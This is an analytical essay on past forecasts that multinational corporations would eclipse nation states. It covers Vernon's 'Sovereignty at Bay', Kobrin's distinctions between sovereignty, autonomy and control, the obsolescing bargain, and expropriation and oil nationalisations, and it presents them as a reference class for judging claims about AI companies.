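# Past Predictions That Multinational Firms Would Eclipse Nation States, and What They Imply for AI Companies

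## Firms, states and what eclipsing a state would mean

A multinational firm is a company that owns and controls operations in more than one country. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, many economists, officials, executives and critics of business argued that such firms were escaping government control, and some concluded that the nation state was finished, at least as an economic unit. People now make similar claims about AI companies, the handful of businesses (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that develop the most capable general AI models. The older predictions have had decades to come true or fail, so they may help in judging the newer ones, but any comparison has to account for the quite different things people meant by firms eclipsing states.

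### One management, many territories

Modern multinationals date from the late nineteenth century, but the term dates only from 1960. The management scholar Stephen Kobrin (2009) recounts in *Sovereignty@Bay* that David Lilienthal, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a conference that year about corporations that have their home in one country but "operate and live under the laws of other countries as well". Lilienthal was also distinguishing two kinds of foreign investment. A Canadian pension fund that buys a few shares in a Brazilian brewery has made a portfolio investment, which pays dividends but gives the fund no say in how the brewery is run. A Canadian brewer that buys the whole brewery and appoints its manager has made a foreign direct investment, which gives the investor control of a business abroad. Multinationals grow by direct investment. The brewer's home government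 is Canada's, because the firm has its headquarters there, and its host government is Brazil's.

People long thought of multinationals as American, but by the early 1990s every industrialised country was a base for a good number of them, according to Raymond Vernon's *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (1993). Vernon was the Harvard economist whose 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* gave the debate its slogan. Multinationals have grown a great deal since then. The world's stock of foreign direct investment averaged 3.8 trillion dollars in the 1990s and reached 57.8 trillion in 2025, according to UNCTAD (2026), the United Nations body for trade and development. Those figures are in current prices, so inflation explains part of the rise, and some of the money only passes through financial centres on its way elsewhere. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates in *Global value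 chains remain at record highs in 2024 despite global shocks* (2026) that multinationals and the companies they control abroad account for more than half of the world's exports.

Legally, however, the multinational firm does not exist. Each company is registered by a particular state under that state's law, so a firm operating in thirty countries ends up, in a phrase Kobrin takes from the lawyer Detlev Vagts, "stringing together corporations created by the laws of different states". The parent company owns the others' shares and so chooses their directors. When governments drew up joint recommendations for these firms, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, they decided that they did not need a precise definition. The OECD (2023) version describes companies or other entities in more than one country, linked in such a way that they may coordinate their operations. In Vernon's account,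 as Eden and Lenway summarise it in *Introduction to the Symposium*, the companies are united by common control, common goals and common ownership of resources spread over many places.

The puzzle arises because a state's authority more or less stops at its border, while the authority of the firm's managers does not. International law forbids a state to send its police or tax inspectors to work in another state without permission, though it leaves states fairly free to judge in their own courts what people did abroad. Suppose a firm sells a medicine through a subsidiary in Italy and keeps the patent in a subsidiary in Ireland. The Italian subsidiary takes in 100 euros, spends 60 on making and selling the medicine, and pays the Irish subsidiary 35 to use the patent, which leaves a reported profit of 5 in Italy. Italian tax officials may suspect that the patent fee is too high, and they can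 contest it, but much of the information they need to judge the patent's worth is held in offices in other countries.

Kobrin argues that no single state has enough information to understand the whole firm, and that thirty governments, each regulating the part of the firm in its own territory, do not amount to one government regulating all of it. Some conduct therefore falls between jurisdictions, which Kobrin calls "underlap". Jurisdictions can also overlap. In an antitrust case involving the British chemical company ICI and the American company DuPont, American courts ordered action that British courts then prohibited. When a state applies its own law to conduct or companies in another state's territory, lawyers call it extraterritoriality. No court stands above the states to settle the resulting disputes, and the OECD's guidelines only call for the governments concerned to cooperate in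 good faith.

Vernon regarded both the multinational firm and the state as legitimate, according to the summary of his books in Lorraine Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000). The firm pursues profit across the globe and answers to shareholders, while the state pursues a mix of economic, social and political aims within one territory and answers to citizens, so they are bound to collide now and then. They are not quite equal, however, because the state gives the firm its legal standing within its borders, and the firm can give the state nothing comparable.

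### Sovereignty, autonomy and control

Much of the argument about firms and states depends on the meanings of "sovereignty", "autonomy" and "control". Kobrin found that writers of the 1970s used these words constantly but rarely defined them. A tax on cigarettes can illustrate the differences between them.

Sovereignty is a state's recognised legal right to be the final authority within its territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines it briefly as supreme authority within a territory, and stresses that authority is a right to command, which is different from the power to get one's way. A sovereign state may tax cigarettes at whatever rate its constitution allows. A tobacco company may employ half a town and hire better lawyers than the finance ministry, but it has no right to set the tax. Its chief executive has authority over the staff, though a law can override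 it. Kobrin distinguishes internal sovereignty, the right to make the rules at home, backed by a monopoly of force, from external sovereignty, under which other states recognise the territory as exclusive and keep out.

Autonomy is a state's practical ability to choose its own policies. For example, a finance minister might want to double the cigarette tax but leave it alone because a neighbouring country sells cigarettes at half the price an hour's drive from the capital. The state still has the legal right to raise the tax, but it has fewer policies worth choosing.

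Control is the ability to make a chosen policy work. If the minister doubles the cigarette tax anyway, and receipts fall because smokers shop across the border or buy from smugglers, the state has chosen freely but failed to get what it wanted. The medicine company's patent fee reduces Italy's receipts from its profits tax in roughly the same way, although the fee, unlike smuggling, may be legal.

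The line between losing sovereignty and losing autonomy or control is less clear than the cigarette example suggests. A state can give up the legal right itself on some subjects. Many members of the European Union, according to the encyclopedia, are sovereign over defence but not over their currencies. Kobrin concedes that the line between autonomy and internal sovereignty is "far from sharp", and that a state could lose so much control that its legal right would mean very little. Kobrin judges that the multinationals of the 1960s and 1970s reduced states' autonomy and control but not to that point, and that the answer is less clear for the firms of the 1990s. Vernon's book shows how easily the terms are confused. Its title refers to sovereignty but its contents deal with autonomy and control, and ten years later Vernon complained that practically every reader remembered the title and scarcely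 anyone the contents.

### Five tests of eclipse

A firm could eclipse a state by taking over its legal position, or by leaving the legal position alone and making it worth less. The predictions ran together at least five separate claims, any of which could be true while the others were false:

1. The firm outweighs states economically.
2. The firm escapes every state's law.
3. The firm wins when its interests and a state's interests clash.
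4. The firm takes over public functions, up to and including the use of force.
5. The firm directs its own home government.

Comparing a firm's sales with a country's gross domestic product overstates the firm's size. GDP counts value added, so the comparable figure for a firm is its own value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells 100 euros' worth of bread and buys 60 euros' worth of flour and power has added 40 euros of value, so measuring it by sales makes it look two and a half times its actual size. The same problem affects world totals. The OECD puts the gross output of multinationals' foreign affiliates at 25.6 trillion dollars in 2023, equal to a quarter of world GDP. But gross output includes what the affiliates bought from others, so their share of world GDP was smaller than that.

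Totals also mislead because multinationals compete with one another and seldom act together. Kobrin cites a United Nations count from the late 1990s of 60,000 multinationals, which together produced about a quarter of global output. The average firm therefore produced about 1/240,000 of the total, though the largest produced far more. Size is only a resource, and a very large firm can still pay a small country's taxes and obey its courts.

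The important word in the claim about law is "every", because a firm that leaves one jurisdiction normally arrives in another. A French subsidiary that refuses an American order by citing French law is still under French law. The head of Dow Chemical once dreamed of a headquarters on a neutral island beholden to no nation, but to escape completely, the firm would also need its customers, staff and property to be out of reach, and those have to be somewhere. Kobrin's argument that the older multinationals left sovereignty intact relies heavily on the same point, that they needed access to territory and states decide who gets it. Partial escape is possible, and the Italian tax office has already encountered it.

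It is hard to count how often firms or states win clashes of interest, because a fair count needs a record of what each side wanted beforehand, and many clashes never become public. A minister may leave the cigarette tax alone to avoid a fight with a tobacco company, or a firm may drop a merger after a private warning from a ministry. A list of open disputes would miss both cases. The count should also consider whether another state backed the firm. If an American company prevails over a foreign ministry because the US government threatened to cut off aid, one state has beaten another, and the outcome is little evidence of corporate power.

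Private firms run prisons, water supplies and toll roads for governments all over the world. Under the fourth test, these contracts are weak evidence that firms are eclipsing states as long as the government sets the terms and can take the work back when the contract ends. The claim becomes serious when a firm makes binding rules or uses force on its own authority, or when a government no longer has the staff and knowledge to do the job itself. A monopoly of force is part of what internal sovereignty means, so a government that could not disarm a company on its own territory would have lost some of its sovereignty as well as control.

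The last claim reverses something Vernon worried about. Vernon thought a state could push its policies into another state's territory through multinationals, with the home government pressing the parent company and the parent company pressing its subsidiary abroad. A firm that directed its home government could do so without breaking any law, since it would have asked for the laws it obeyed, and without standing out in a table of GDP. The home state might even look stronger from outside. Evidence of such control is hard to collect. Successful lobbying is weak evidence, because governments often want what their big firms want anyway. A government that acts against its own declared aims at a firm's urging is better evidence.

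### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new one that their outcomes help to predict it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains the idea with a story from the 1970s, when Kahneman was leading a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel. The members privately guessed how long they still needed, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had made a similar guess, how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years, though Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke. The general method is to start from what usually happens in the class, then adjust for what is known about the case in hand. Kahneman says this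 depends on the forecaster having chosen the class properly.

Experimental evidence supports the habit. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Less than an hour of training, given to randomly assigned participants, improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked a box for each principle they used in a forecast. Forecasts that drew on comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box. The forecasters chose when to use a comparison, so some of that gap may come from differences between the questions or the forecasters. The questions also ran for months, whereas a claim about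 firms and states can take decades to settle.

The natural reference class to try for AI companies is the multinationals that people also predicted would eclipse states. If the two belong in one class, we can use how those multinationals fared on each of the five tests as a baseline and adjust it for the ways AI companies differ.

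## The predictions of 1967 to 1974

In June 1967 George Ball, who had recently left office as the second-ranking official in the US State Department, praised the multinational corporation in *Fortune* magazine as a modern concept for a modern age. He called the nation state "a very old-fashioned idea", badly adapted to a complex world (quoted in Krogh 2012). In 1969 Charles Kindleberger, an economist at MIT, wrote that the nation state was "just about through as an economic unit".

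In Kobrin's account, Ball's main complaint was that national boundaries were too narrow for firms to bring together the money, materials, workers and customers that modern production needed. Ball wanted a political authority above the states to match the scale of the firms, but he doubted that governments would agree to create one. He instead proposed a treaty under which an international body would charter "world corporations" that belonged to no country.

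Raymond Vernon, whose *Sovereignty at Bay* appeared in 1971, dismissed the stateless global corporation as "assuming the problem away", according to *Multinationals Revisited* (Niehuss, 1979), a lawyer's review of Vernon's next book on the subject. Governments were quarrelling over who had authority over these firms, and the treaty would have required the same governments to agree to give most of that authority up.

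The American law professor Arthur Selwyn Miller went further than Ball and gave dates for his prediction. In *Technology, the Evolution of the Transnational Corporation, and the Nation-State* (1972), he expected a new form of social order to make the traditional nation state obsolescent by 2000 or 2020. He called the essay speculative and admitted to speaking rashly.

### From cheap telephone calls to helpless governments

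Most of these writers shared a chain of reasoning, even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was welcome. The reasoning starts with transport and communication. Miller's example is Tradex, a Geneva trading company that the American firm Cargill directed from Minneapolis. Tradex dealt with plants and outlets all over the world, and Miller thought it could not have existed without telephones, teleprinters, airmail, better cargo ships and aircraft that could carry a manager to wherever something had gone wrong. Miller added that the technology only made such firms possible. American governments had also encouraged big business for decades through their tax, procurement and regulatory policies, and could presumably have done otherwise.

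Once managers can supervise distant plants day to day, they can divide one production process among several countries. The British economist Robin Murray, in *The Internationalization of Capital and the Nation State* (1971), pointed to IBM, which made specialised parts at nine main plants outside the United States, and to Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, which were linking their factories across Western Europe. A government that took over a single plant in such a network might end up with a factory that made one component for machines assembled elsewhere.

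Firms could also raise money in many places. In 1968 President Johnson restricted the money that American companies could send abroad to invest, because too many dollars were leaving the country. Murray reports that until then the companies had paid for about a quarter of their foreign operations with money from the United States. After the restrictions, they borrowed most of that sum on the Eurodollar market, which lends dollars deposited in banks outside the United States. Murray put the market at about 35 billion dollars, up from 5 billion in 1963. The restrictions cut the outflow of dollars but did little to stop American firms from expanding abroad, since a good part of the money was already out of the government's reach.

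Meanwhile, governments were asking more of companies than ever. Vernon observed that governments in the twentieth century had taken on responsibility for raising their citizens' welfare and relied on private firms for much of it. A minister who has promised jobs and exports needs a firm to build the factory. If that firm can choose among a dozen other countries, its plans may not fit the minister's, and the minister has reason to question its loyalty.

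Governments had little reliable information about what the firms were doing, which made all of this harder to handle. In the mid-1970s, a writer reviewing several new books on multinationals in The New York Review of Books found that the basic American figures still came from a 1966 Commerce Department survey. When the government sent a questionnaire to 500 companies in 1970, only 298 replied. The reviewer added that many multinationals kept one set of books for the tax collector and another for themselves, and that most European countries lacked the staff to compile even the inaccurate set. Although most of the largest multinationals were American, the US government could not say how much they invested or how many people they employed abroad, and smaller host countries knew less.

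Firms planned across borders, while each government could see and control only the operations inside its own. The writers concluded that this arrangement could not last. Miller found a precedent in American history. In the late nineteenth century many companies outgrew the individual states, and once no single state could regulate them, the federal government had to. Miller thought that multinational firms might break down national borders in the same way. Alternatively, the firms might become governing institutions themselves and overtake the state, as the state had once overtaken the church.

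The precedent is weaker than it looks. When railways and oil companies became too big for Ohio to regulate, the federal government already had courts, an army and the constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. No such government had authority over France, Brazil and the United States. Without one, the same pressures were more likely to lead national governments to keep regulating badly or to bargain with one another.

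Murray, writing from the left, approached this gap by asking what firms need governments to do. He listed six things that a capitalist economy needs some public body to do: protect property, remove obstacles to trade, manage the overall economy, supply common inputs such as trained workers, energy and research, soften social conflict, and defend the home economy's interests against foreigners. As long as a firm worked in one country, that country's government did most of this for it. When the firm expanded abroad, it operated beyond its government's territory, a mismatch Murray called "territorial non-coincidence".

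Somebody still had to do this work abroad. The home government could do it by annexing the territory or by pressing a weaker government to act as its agent. Host governments might do it willingly, as those of Western Europe mostly did. Governments could also do some of it together. Or firms could do it themselves. The East India Company had its own army, and in Murray's day the companies that owned undersea cables ran patrol boats to keep fishing vessels from damaging them. But policing and road-building are expensive for a single firm, and firms generally prefer that others pay for them.

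Most firms therefore had no wish to see the state disappear. A company with a separate, self-contained factory in each country might like the existing system very much, since it could play governments off against one another and register in Curaçao, Malta or Luxembourg. Companies that moved parts between factories across borders had more reason to want governments to act together. So Murray rejected a claim in *Monthly Review*, an American socialist magazine, that multinationals and nations were "irrevocably opposed". But Murray did expect the growing mismatch to weaken individual states, above all in their power to steer their economies.

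### Welcome and alarm

Some people hoped the predictions were right. *Domestic in Every Place, Foreign in None* (Benke, 2023) describes a circle of American executives, consultants and self-styled futurists who in the late 1960s and early 1970s presented the multinational corporation as a route to world peace. Roy Ash, the president of the conglomerate Litton Industries, wrote in 1971 that a supranational agency would one day charter such companies, and that they might as well have their headquarters on the moon. He hoped they would prepare the way for the political unity of mankind. Herman Kahn, known for his writing about nuclear war, told the National Association of Manufacturers that business would take over some of the work of government. An internal memo called his talk the surprise success of the association's 1969 conference. In February 1972 the Nixon administration gathered about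 1,500 people in Washington for a conference on what business would be like in 1990, where the chairman of Dow Chemical described the multinational as "the new melting pot".

Others dreaded much the same future. The best known were Richard Barnet and Ronald Müller, who argued in *Global Reach* (1974) that the managers of global corporations wanted to rise above the nation state and remake it in the process. They feared most for poor countries, where they thought foreign firms took very high profits and brought in technology that distorted the local economy. They also thought the United States was coming to resemble Latin America, at the mercy of corporations it could not control. American trade unions worried about losing jobs to foreign plants.

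In 1971 two Democrats in Congress, James Burke and Vance Hartke, introduced a bill that would have taxed the foreign income of American companies more heavily and limited their investment abroad. The unions backed it. Benke argues that business lobbyists and Nixon officials borrowed the futurists' language to defeat the bill. Business groups had previously complained mostly about attacks on free enterprise. Now they could say they stood for a peaceful and united world economy that the bill's supporters were trying to hold back. The futurists may still have been sincere, and several of them, including Kahn, had been saying such things before the bill existed. But people with money at stake had a reason to repeat the boldest versions.

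Critics then repeated those versions. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Barnet and Müller had uncritically accepted a few companies' claims to have risen above nationality. The reviewer could find no giant multinational without a clear home country, and mentioned IBM, which liked to advertise that the head of its foreign business was French but was plainly an American company. Executives and their fiercest opponents agreed that firms were leaving the nation state behind, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because the opponents had drawn partly on the executives' speeches.

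### Forecasts that could fail

Most of the predictions were too vague to be clearly proved wrong. Nobody can say, for example, when an idea has proved badly adapted. In 1973 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Multinational Corporations* included a prediction that "ecopolitics" would replace geopolitics as the main force in world affairs during the last quarter of the century. The prediction specified a period but gave no way to tell whether it had come true.

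A few predictions were numerical. A 1968 article archived on Laetus in Praesens, an online collection of essays on international organisations, cited an estimate that 300 multinationals would control 75 per cent of the world's productive capacity within a decade. Karl Sauvant, of the University of Pennsylvania, was more moderate, estimating that multinationals accounted for about a quarter of the world's marketable output in 1968 and would reach a third by the end of the 1970s and more than half by the 1990s.

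Sauvant's forecast is an extrapolation. For multinationals' share of world output to double in about 25 years, their output has to grow nearly 3 percentage points faster each year than the world economy. If that went on for another 25 years, multinationals would produce the world's entire output by about 2018, so the gap in growth rates had to close at some point.

The United Nations estimated that multinationals produced about a quarter of all global output in the late 1990s. Sauvant's figure was for marketable output, which leaves out things like state schools and police. If such services made up a quarter of the world economy, the UN's estimate would equal a third of marketable output, roughly the share Sauvant expected multinationals to have twenty years earlier.

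The estimate that 300 firms would control three-quarters of the world's productive capacity by the late 1970s looks worse. If "productive capacity" meant industry alone, and industry accounted for a third of world output, those firms would have controlled a quarter of everything the world produced. The United Nations' figure for the late 1990s was also a quarter of world output, but it covered 60,000 firms, many of them in services. For the estimate to have come true even twenty years late, 300 of those firms would have had to produce the whole quarter and the other 59,700 nothing. Howard Perlmutter, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had published an article called *Super-giant firms in the future* in 1968. In an interview reported in *1985 — the year of super-giants* (Crew, 1979), he still expected the multinationals of the day to be dwarfed by their successors within a decade,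 and governments and unions to accept this calmly.

In a 1980 article, the Polish economist Jan Winiecki compared several forecasts of growing corporate domination with the record of the 1970s and found striking discrepancies. He traced the forecasts to trends from the 1960s. His examples of this kind of reasoning included Kahn's paper at the 1972 Washington conference and Robert Lattès's 1969 French book, *Mille milliards de dollars*.

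Part of Winiecki's evidence was the ratio of foreign businesses that American companies had given up to subsidiaries they had opened or expanded. If companies open 100 foreign subsidiaries in a year and sell or close 40, their foreign network grows by 60, but counting only the openings would put the growth at 100. The ratio is crude, because it gives a small sales office the same weight as an oil refinery. Winiecki also cited three articles from *Fortune*, dated 1968, 1973 and 1977, each gloomier about multinationals than the one before. The last was titled "Why the Multinational Tide Is Ebbing".

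Foreign direct investment recovered and has grown many times over since 1980. A forecaster who had extrapolated the trend of the 1970s would also have been wrong, in the opposite direction. Winiecki's check is good evidence against the forecasters' method and timing, but weaker evidence on whether firms would eventually gain on states.

### Dissent at the time

The sceptics' simplest objection, which did not depend on the data of the 1970s, was that the phenomenon was old. According to figures from the historian Mira Wilkins, cited by the reviewer in *The New York Review of Books*, American investment abroad was worth about 7 per cent of the country's national product in both 1914 and 1929, and 8 per cent in 1970. Murray had noted that American direct investment abroad was more than five times its 1950 level. Given both sets of figures, much of the post-war boom looks like a recovery from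 the decline during the Depression and the war.

The reviewer called the spread of multinationals "a change in degree, not kind". One reason was that Washington also had little say over where General Motors put its plants inside the United States, so a government could lack control over investment even within its own borders. But the figures don't show how the type of investment changed. In 1914 much of the money was in plantations and mines, and by 1970 far more of it was in factories, which managers could combine across countries as IBM did.

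Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 1973 that the growth of firms operating across borders reinforced the nation state rather than challenging it (quoted in Kobrin). Such firms need access to territory, and governments decide who gets it. If five companies want to mine the same copper deposit, the permit is valuable, and it becomes more valuable if a sixth company wants it too.

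Huntington's argument works well for copper and less well for a factory making shirts or radios, which could go in any of thirty countries. Governments compete for such factories. Murray had noticed that Ireland offered foreign investors better terms than it gave its own firms. The argument therefore holds best where a country has something companies cannot get elsewhere, such as an oilfield or a very large market.

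Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, argued in 1970 that mutual dependence among countries was a myth where the strongest were concerned. The United States was so much bigger than most of its trading partners that it could manage without any one of them far more easily than they could manage without it. Waltz also used an undemanding definition of sovereignty, under which a state was sovereign if it decided for itself how to deal with its problems. By that definition, a government that gives a company a tax break under pressure is still sovereign because it made the decision itself, even if the decision was bad or there were few alternatives.

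Robert Gilpin, another political scientist, argued in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) that American companies had spread across the world because American power had made the world safe and open for them. On this view, the multinationals depended on a particular state and would be in trouble if its power declined. This seriously weakens the claim that the growth of American firms showed that states in general were in retreat. Still, a host government such as Chile's or Canada's may not have cared much whether the pressure on it came from a company or from the state behind the company.

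Murray also had a critic on the left, Bill Warren (1971), who replied in the next issue of *New Left Review* under the same title. Warren complained that Murray dated the internationalisation of business sometimes from 1904 and sometimes from 1950, which matters a great deal if it is supposed to have weakened the state ever since. Warren thought that the state had gained power over large firms in the post-war years. Government spending, planning and regulation had all grown in the same decades as the multinationals, so state power and multinational business could evidently grow together.

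By the end of the 1970s, officials had also become less worried. Fred Bergsten, who was in charge of international affairs at the US Treasury, said in November 1978 that most governments could deal effectively with multinational firms and that much of the hysteria had died down. Niehuss, who quotes the remark, suspected that the calm was only a lull, since worries about international investment had come and gone before.

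### Did the mainstream predict the end of the state?

Kobrin argues that the mainstream writers of this period, including Vernon, never predicted the end of the nation state. The opening of *Sovereignty at Bay* seems to contradict this. Vernon began, "Suddenly, it seems, the sovereign states are feeling naked," and wrote in the next sentence that sovereignty and national economic strength appeared "curiously drained of meaning".

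But Vernon hedged both sentences by describing how things seem and how governments feel, and the rest of the book is drier. It came out of a Harvard project that studied 187 of the largest American multinationals. It covers the themes introduced in section 1, such as disputed taxes, overlapping laws, and the tendency of host governments to gain bargaining power once a foreign firm has sunk its money in the country.

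Vernon's remedies, as Eden lists them, were also undramatic. He wanted governments to tax a multinational's profits as one sum and divide the proceeds, coordinate their policies where their jurisdictions overlap, make firms disclose more, and hold them accountable to an international organisation. All of this requires working governments. An article that Vernon published in 1968, under nearly the same title, also suggests that nation states would remain. Murray quotes its description of new international institutions that "sit alongside the system of nation-states".

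Vernon spent years trying to correct the impression the title had made. In *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after*, Vernon (1981) objected to being linked with the idea that the state was "done for, finished off by the multinational enterprise". He had meant the title to sum up three propositions: governments would be reluctant to give up the benefits that multinationals brought, a subsidiary could never serve the interests of one country single-mindedly, and states would inevitably use the firms as channels for influencing other states.

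In a footnote, Vernon acknowledged that Gilpin had used the phrase "sovereignty at bay" for a theory without counting Vernon among its believers, and added that others had been less careful. Vernon (1993) later advised young authors to resist a title "that carries only half the message". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2015) still presents *Sovereignty at Bay* as an argument that technology and trade were making the nation state an anachronism.

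Vernon's later account of his own book deserves some suspicion, because he wrote it after the alarm had died down and might have been recasting his earlier views. However, it agrees with the 1968 article and the proposals in the book itself, which were published before he had any reason to be embarrassed. Kobrin is right about Vernon. Niehuss may also be right that the book helped cause the alarm, since far more people would have read its title and first page than its chapter on taxation.

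It is harder to tell what the rest of the mainstream predicted. Kindleberger's famous sentence is about the state "as an economic unit", which is narrower than the state as a whole. In 1970, Kindleberger and Paul Goldberg also wrote that the recurring problems with international firms were "fortunately" limited to taxation, antitrust, the balance of payments, export controls and securities regulation. They would hardly have written that if they thought the state was about to disappear. Ball did think the state was obsolete, but he doubted that governments would create anything above it, so he must have expected it to continue despite its shortcomings. Kindleberger and Ball predicted that states would lose autonomy and control, though their language suggested a good deal more.

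Miller, however, did predict that the nation state would become obsolescent and gave a date for it, and Ash looked forward to political unity. Kobrin acknowledges that arguments about the end of sovereignty were common at the time. His claim holds for the considered views of the best-known economists in the debate, but not for everything that executives, lawyers and officials were telling the public.

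In his 1981 article, Vernon also admitted that he had failed to foresee the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, when the governments of oil-producing countries took over decisions about prices and output that a few Western companies had made for decades. Eden describes his frustration at this as palpable. Vernon concluded that scholars have to live with the risk of overlooking the factor that decides events.

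## Expropriation and the obsolescing bargain, 1960 to 2006

Vernon did not foresee the oil crisis, but his book contained much of the explanation for it. He argued that a host government gains power over a firm once the firm has invested, so the terms that attracted the firm rarely last. He called this the obsolescing bargain. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America were using that power while Ball, Kindleberger and Miller were writing about the decline of the state. Between 1960 and 1985 they forced foreign owners to give up businesses on nearly 600 occasions, some of which covered hundreds of properties.

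Gordon (1974), in *Expropriation, Threats of Expropriation and Developmental Policy*, treated intervention, nationalisation, expropriation and confiscation as different levels of the same thing. Roughly, intervention means that a government takes over a company's management, though it may leave the ownership alone. Nationalisation usually covers a whole industry, and confiscation means that the owner gets no compensation. Here, expropriation means any forced taking of a firm's property, with or without compensation.

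### The bargain over a mine

Suppose a foreign company is considering a copper mine that would cost 100 million dollars to build. Once open, the mine would bring in 30 million a year after running costs for ten years, and then nothing. The company can earn 15 per cent a year on similar projects elsewhere, so it will not accept less here. Recovering its 100 million with that return would take about 20 million a year, the same as repaying a ten-year bank loan at 15 per cent interest. That leaves about 10 million a year for the host government. If the government insists on 12 million, the company will build its mine in another country and the government will get nothing.

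Suppose the company and the government agree that the government will take 10 million a year, and the company builds the mine. The 100 million has now been spent on a pit and a crusher that can't be moved. The company needed 20 million a year to justify investing, but now it does better to stay as long as it earns more than it would by leaving, which is close to zero. If the government raises its take to 29 million, the company is still better off staying and collecting 1 million a year, though it would have been better off never investing. Even if the government waits five years before raising its take, the company receives only 105 million over the ten years for its 100 million, a return of about 1.5 per cent a year.

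Actual settlements fall between these limits. McMillan and Waxman (2007), in *Profit Sharing Between Governments and Multinationals in Natural Resource Extraction*, use a standard formula from bargaining theory to calculate where. Each side gets what it could earn without a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds. The share depends on bargaining strength. The figures below, in millions of dollars a year, assume equal strength. The last row describes a factory with the same costs and income as the mine.

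| Situation | Firm's income without a deal | Host's income without a deal | Host gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Mine built, host cannot run it | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Mine built, host could run it and earn 20 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Factory that needs the firm's new designs | 0 | 2 | 16 | 14 |

The host government's position improves when the company spends its money and again when local engineers learn the work. The government's view of the company also tends to sour. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the longer a firm stays, the less the government thinks it is getting in return, especially if the project is far more profitable than expected and the profits go abroad. The minister who signed the contract needed a mine, but by the time his successor takes office the mine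 is already built and 20 million dollars a year is leaving the country.

Investors can anticipate this, which limits how much a government can take. If the company thinks there is a one in twenty chance each year that the state will seize the mine without paying, it needs nearly 25 million a year instead of 20 before it will build. The most the government can ask for at the outset then falls from about 10 million to about 5. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) found a similar effect in 83 developing economies. A one standard deviation improvement in a country's expropriation risk rating was associated with 72 per cent more foreign direct investment, a much larger effect than for any other institutional feature in the study. The ratings are a commercial firm's judgements, and the raters may mark down countries that investors already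 avoid, so the true effect could be smaller.

### Factories that need new designs

The factory in the last row of the table makes radios. A government that seizes it gets the building, the machines and this year's model, but that model will be obsolete in three years, and the designs for the next one are in the parent company's laboratory abroad. The host could therefore earn very little by running the factory alone, so the firm keeps 14 million a year, compared with 5 million for a mine that local engineers can operate.

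When the factory needs new machines, the firm's bargaining position improves again. If the machines cost another 100 million dollars, the firm can still spend that money elsewhere, so the government has to let the firm keep about 20 million a year, as it did at the beginning. A firm that invests in instalments never has all its money at risk at once. The same reasoning applies to any business whose product quickly becomes outdated, including an AI company that sells access to its latest model.

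Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that the relative power of firm and government affected the outcome, but that power in manufacturing did not inherently shift to the host government over time, as it did in mining and oil. Power could shift to the government where the technology was mature and the subsidiary worked largely on its own. Where the technology was changing, or the factory was one link in an international chain like IBM's, the firm lost power very slowly and might even gain it.

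Kobrin measured success by the percentage of the subsidiary that the parent company owned, since many governments at the time wanted foreigners to sell shares to local people. This measure is awkward because it ignores what each side wanted. A parent with 60 per cent has done badly if it wanted the whole company and the government wanted it to hold half, but rather well if it wanted two-thirds and the government wanted it to hold 40 per cent. A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil and Mexico, but allowing for this left the results largely unchanged.

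Case studies support the same conclusion. Eden and colleagues describe Bennett and Sharpe's research on car makers in Mexico, where the government's bargaining position was strongest when the companies entered, because they wanted to sell to Mexicans. The companies gained bargaining power once their plants were buying seats and glass from Mexican suppliers, since closing a plant would then have hurt the suppliers too. Vachani found that in India between 1973 and 1985, foreign firms with more technology and larger investments were better able to keep their terms over a series of negotiations. The finding about size fits poorly with the simplest version of the mine story, in which a larger investment just gives the government more leverage over the firm.

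Many business scholars concluded that Vernon's model was no longer useful, because governments had stopped screening foreign investors and started courting them. Eden and her colleagues kept the idea of bargaining but dropped the assumption that it always shifts in the host's favour. In their version, firms and governments negotiate repeatedly over taxes, standards and other matters, and either side may do better in a given round. This version fits more cases than Vernon's but predicts less, because almost any outcome is consistent with it.

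### Oil

The original model worked best in the oil industry. Venezuela began exporting oil in 1917 under a military dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez, who gave American companies cheap concessions and used the revenue to build an army and a bureaucracy. According to McMillan and Waxman, bargaining power then shifted to the government in stages. In 1958 the government raised its tax on oil to ten percentage points above the American rate. It then set up a national oil company, whose staff learned enough about the business to strengthen the government's position in later negotiations. In the mid-1970s the state took over the industry.

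Governments that acted too early, or alone, did much worse. Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951. An embargo cut Iran's exports, and in 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed him. The companies could replace Iranian oil with oil from Iran's neighbours, so refusing to buy it cost them little. If Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia had nationalised in the same year, the companies would have had far fewer other sources of oil.

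Oil companies did have fewer countries to turn to in the 1970s. A 1974 United Nations report called the oil exporters' successes "spectacular" and noted how far the ownership and control of oil in OPEC countries had changed in under five years. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry* (Mahdavi 2014) counts 45 oil nationalisations since the 1930s, most of them in the 1970s, and compares them statistically with the countries and years that had none. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high, when few domestic institutions could restrain the leader, and after other governments had already done so. Mahdavi explains the last finding by arguing that each nationalisation made retaliation against the next one less likely.

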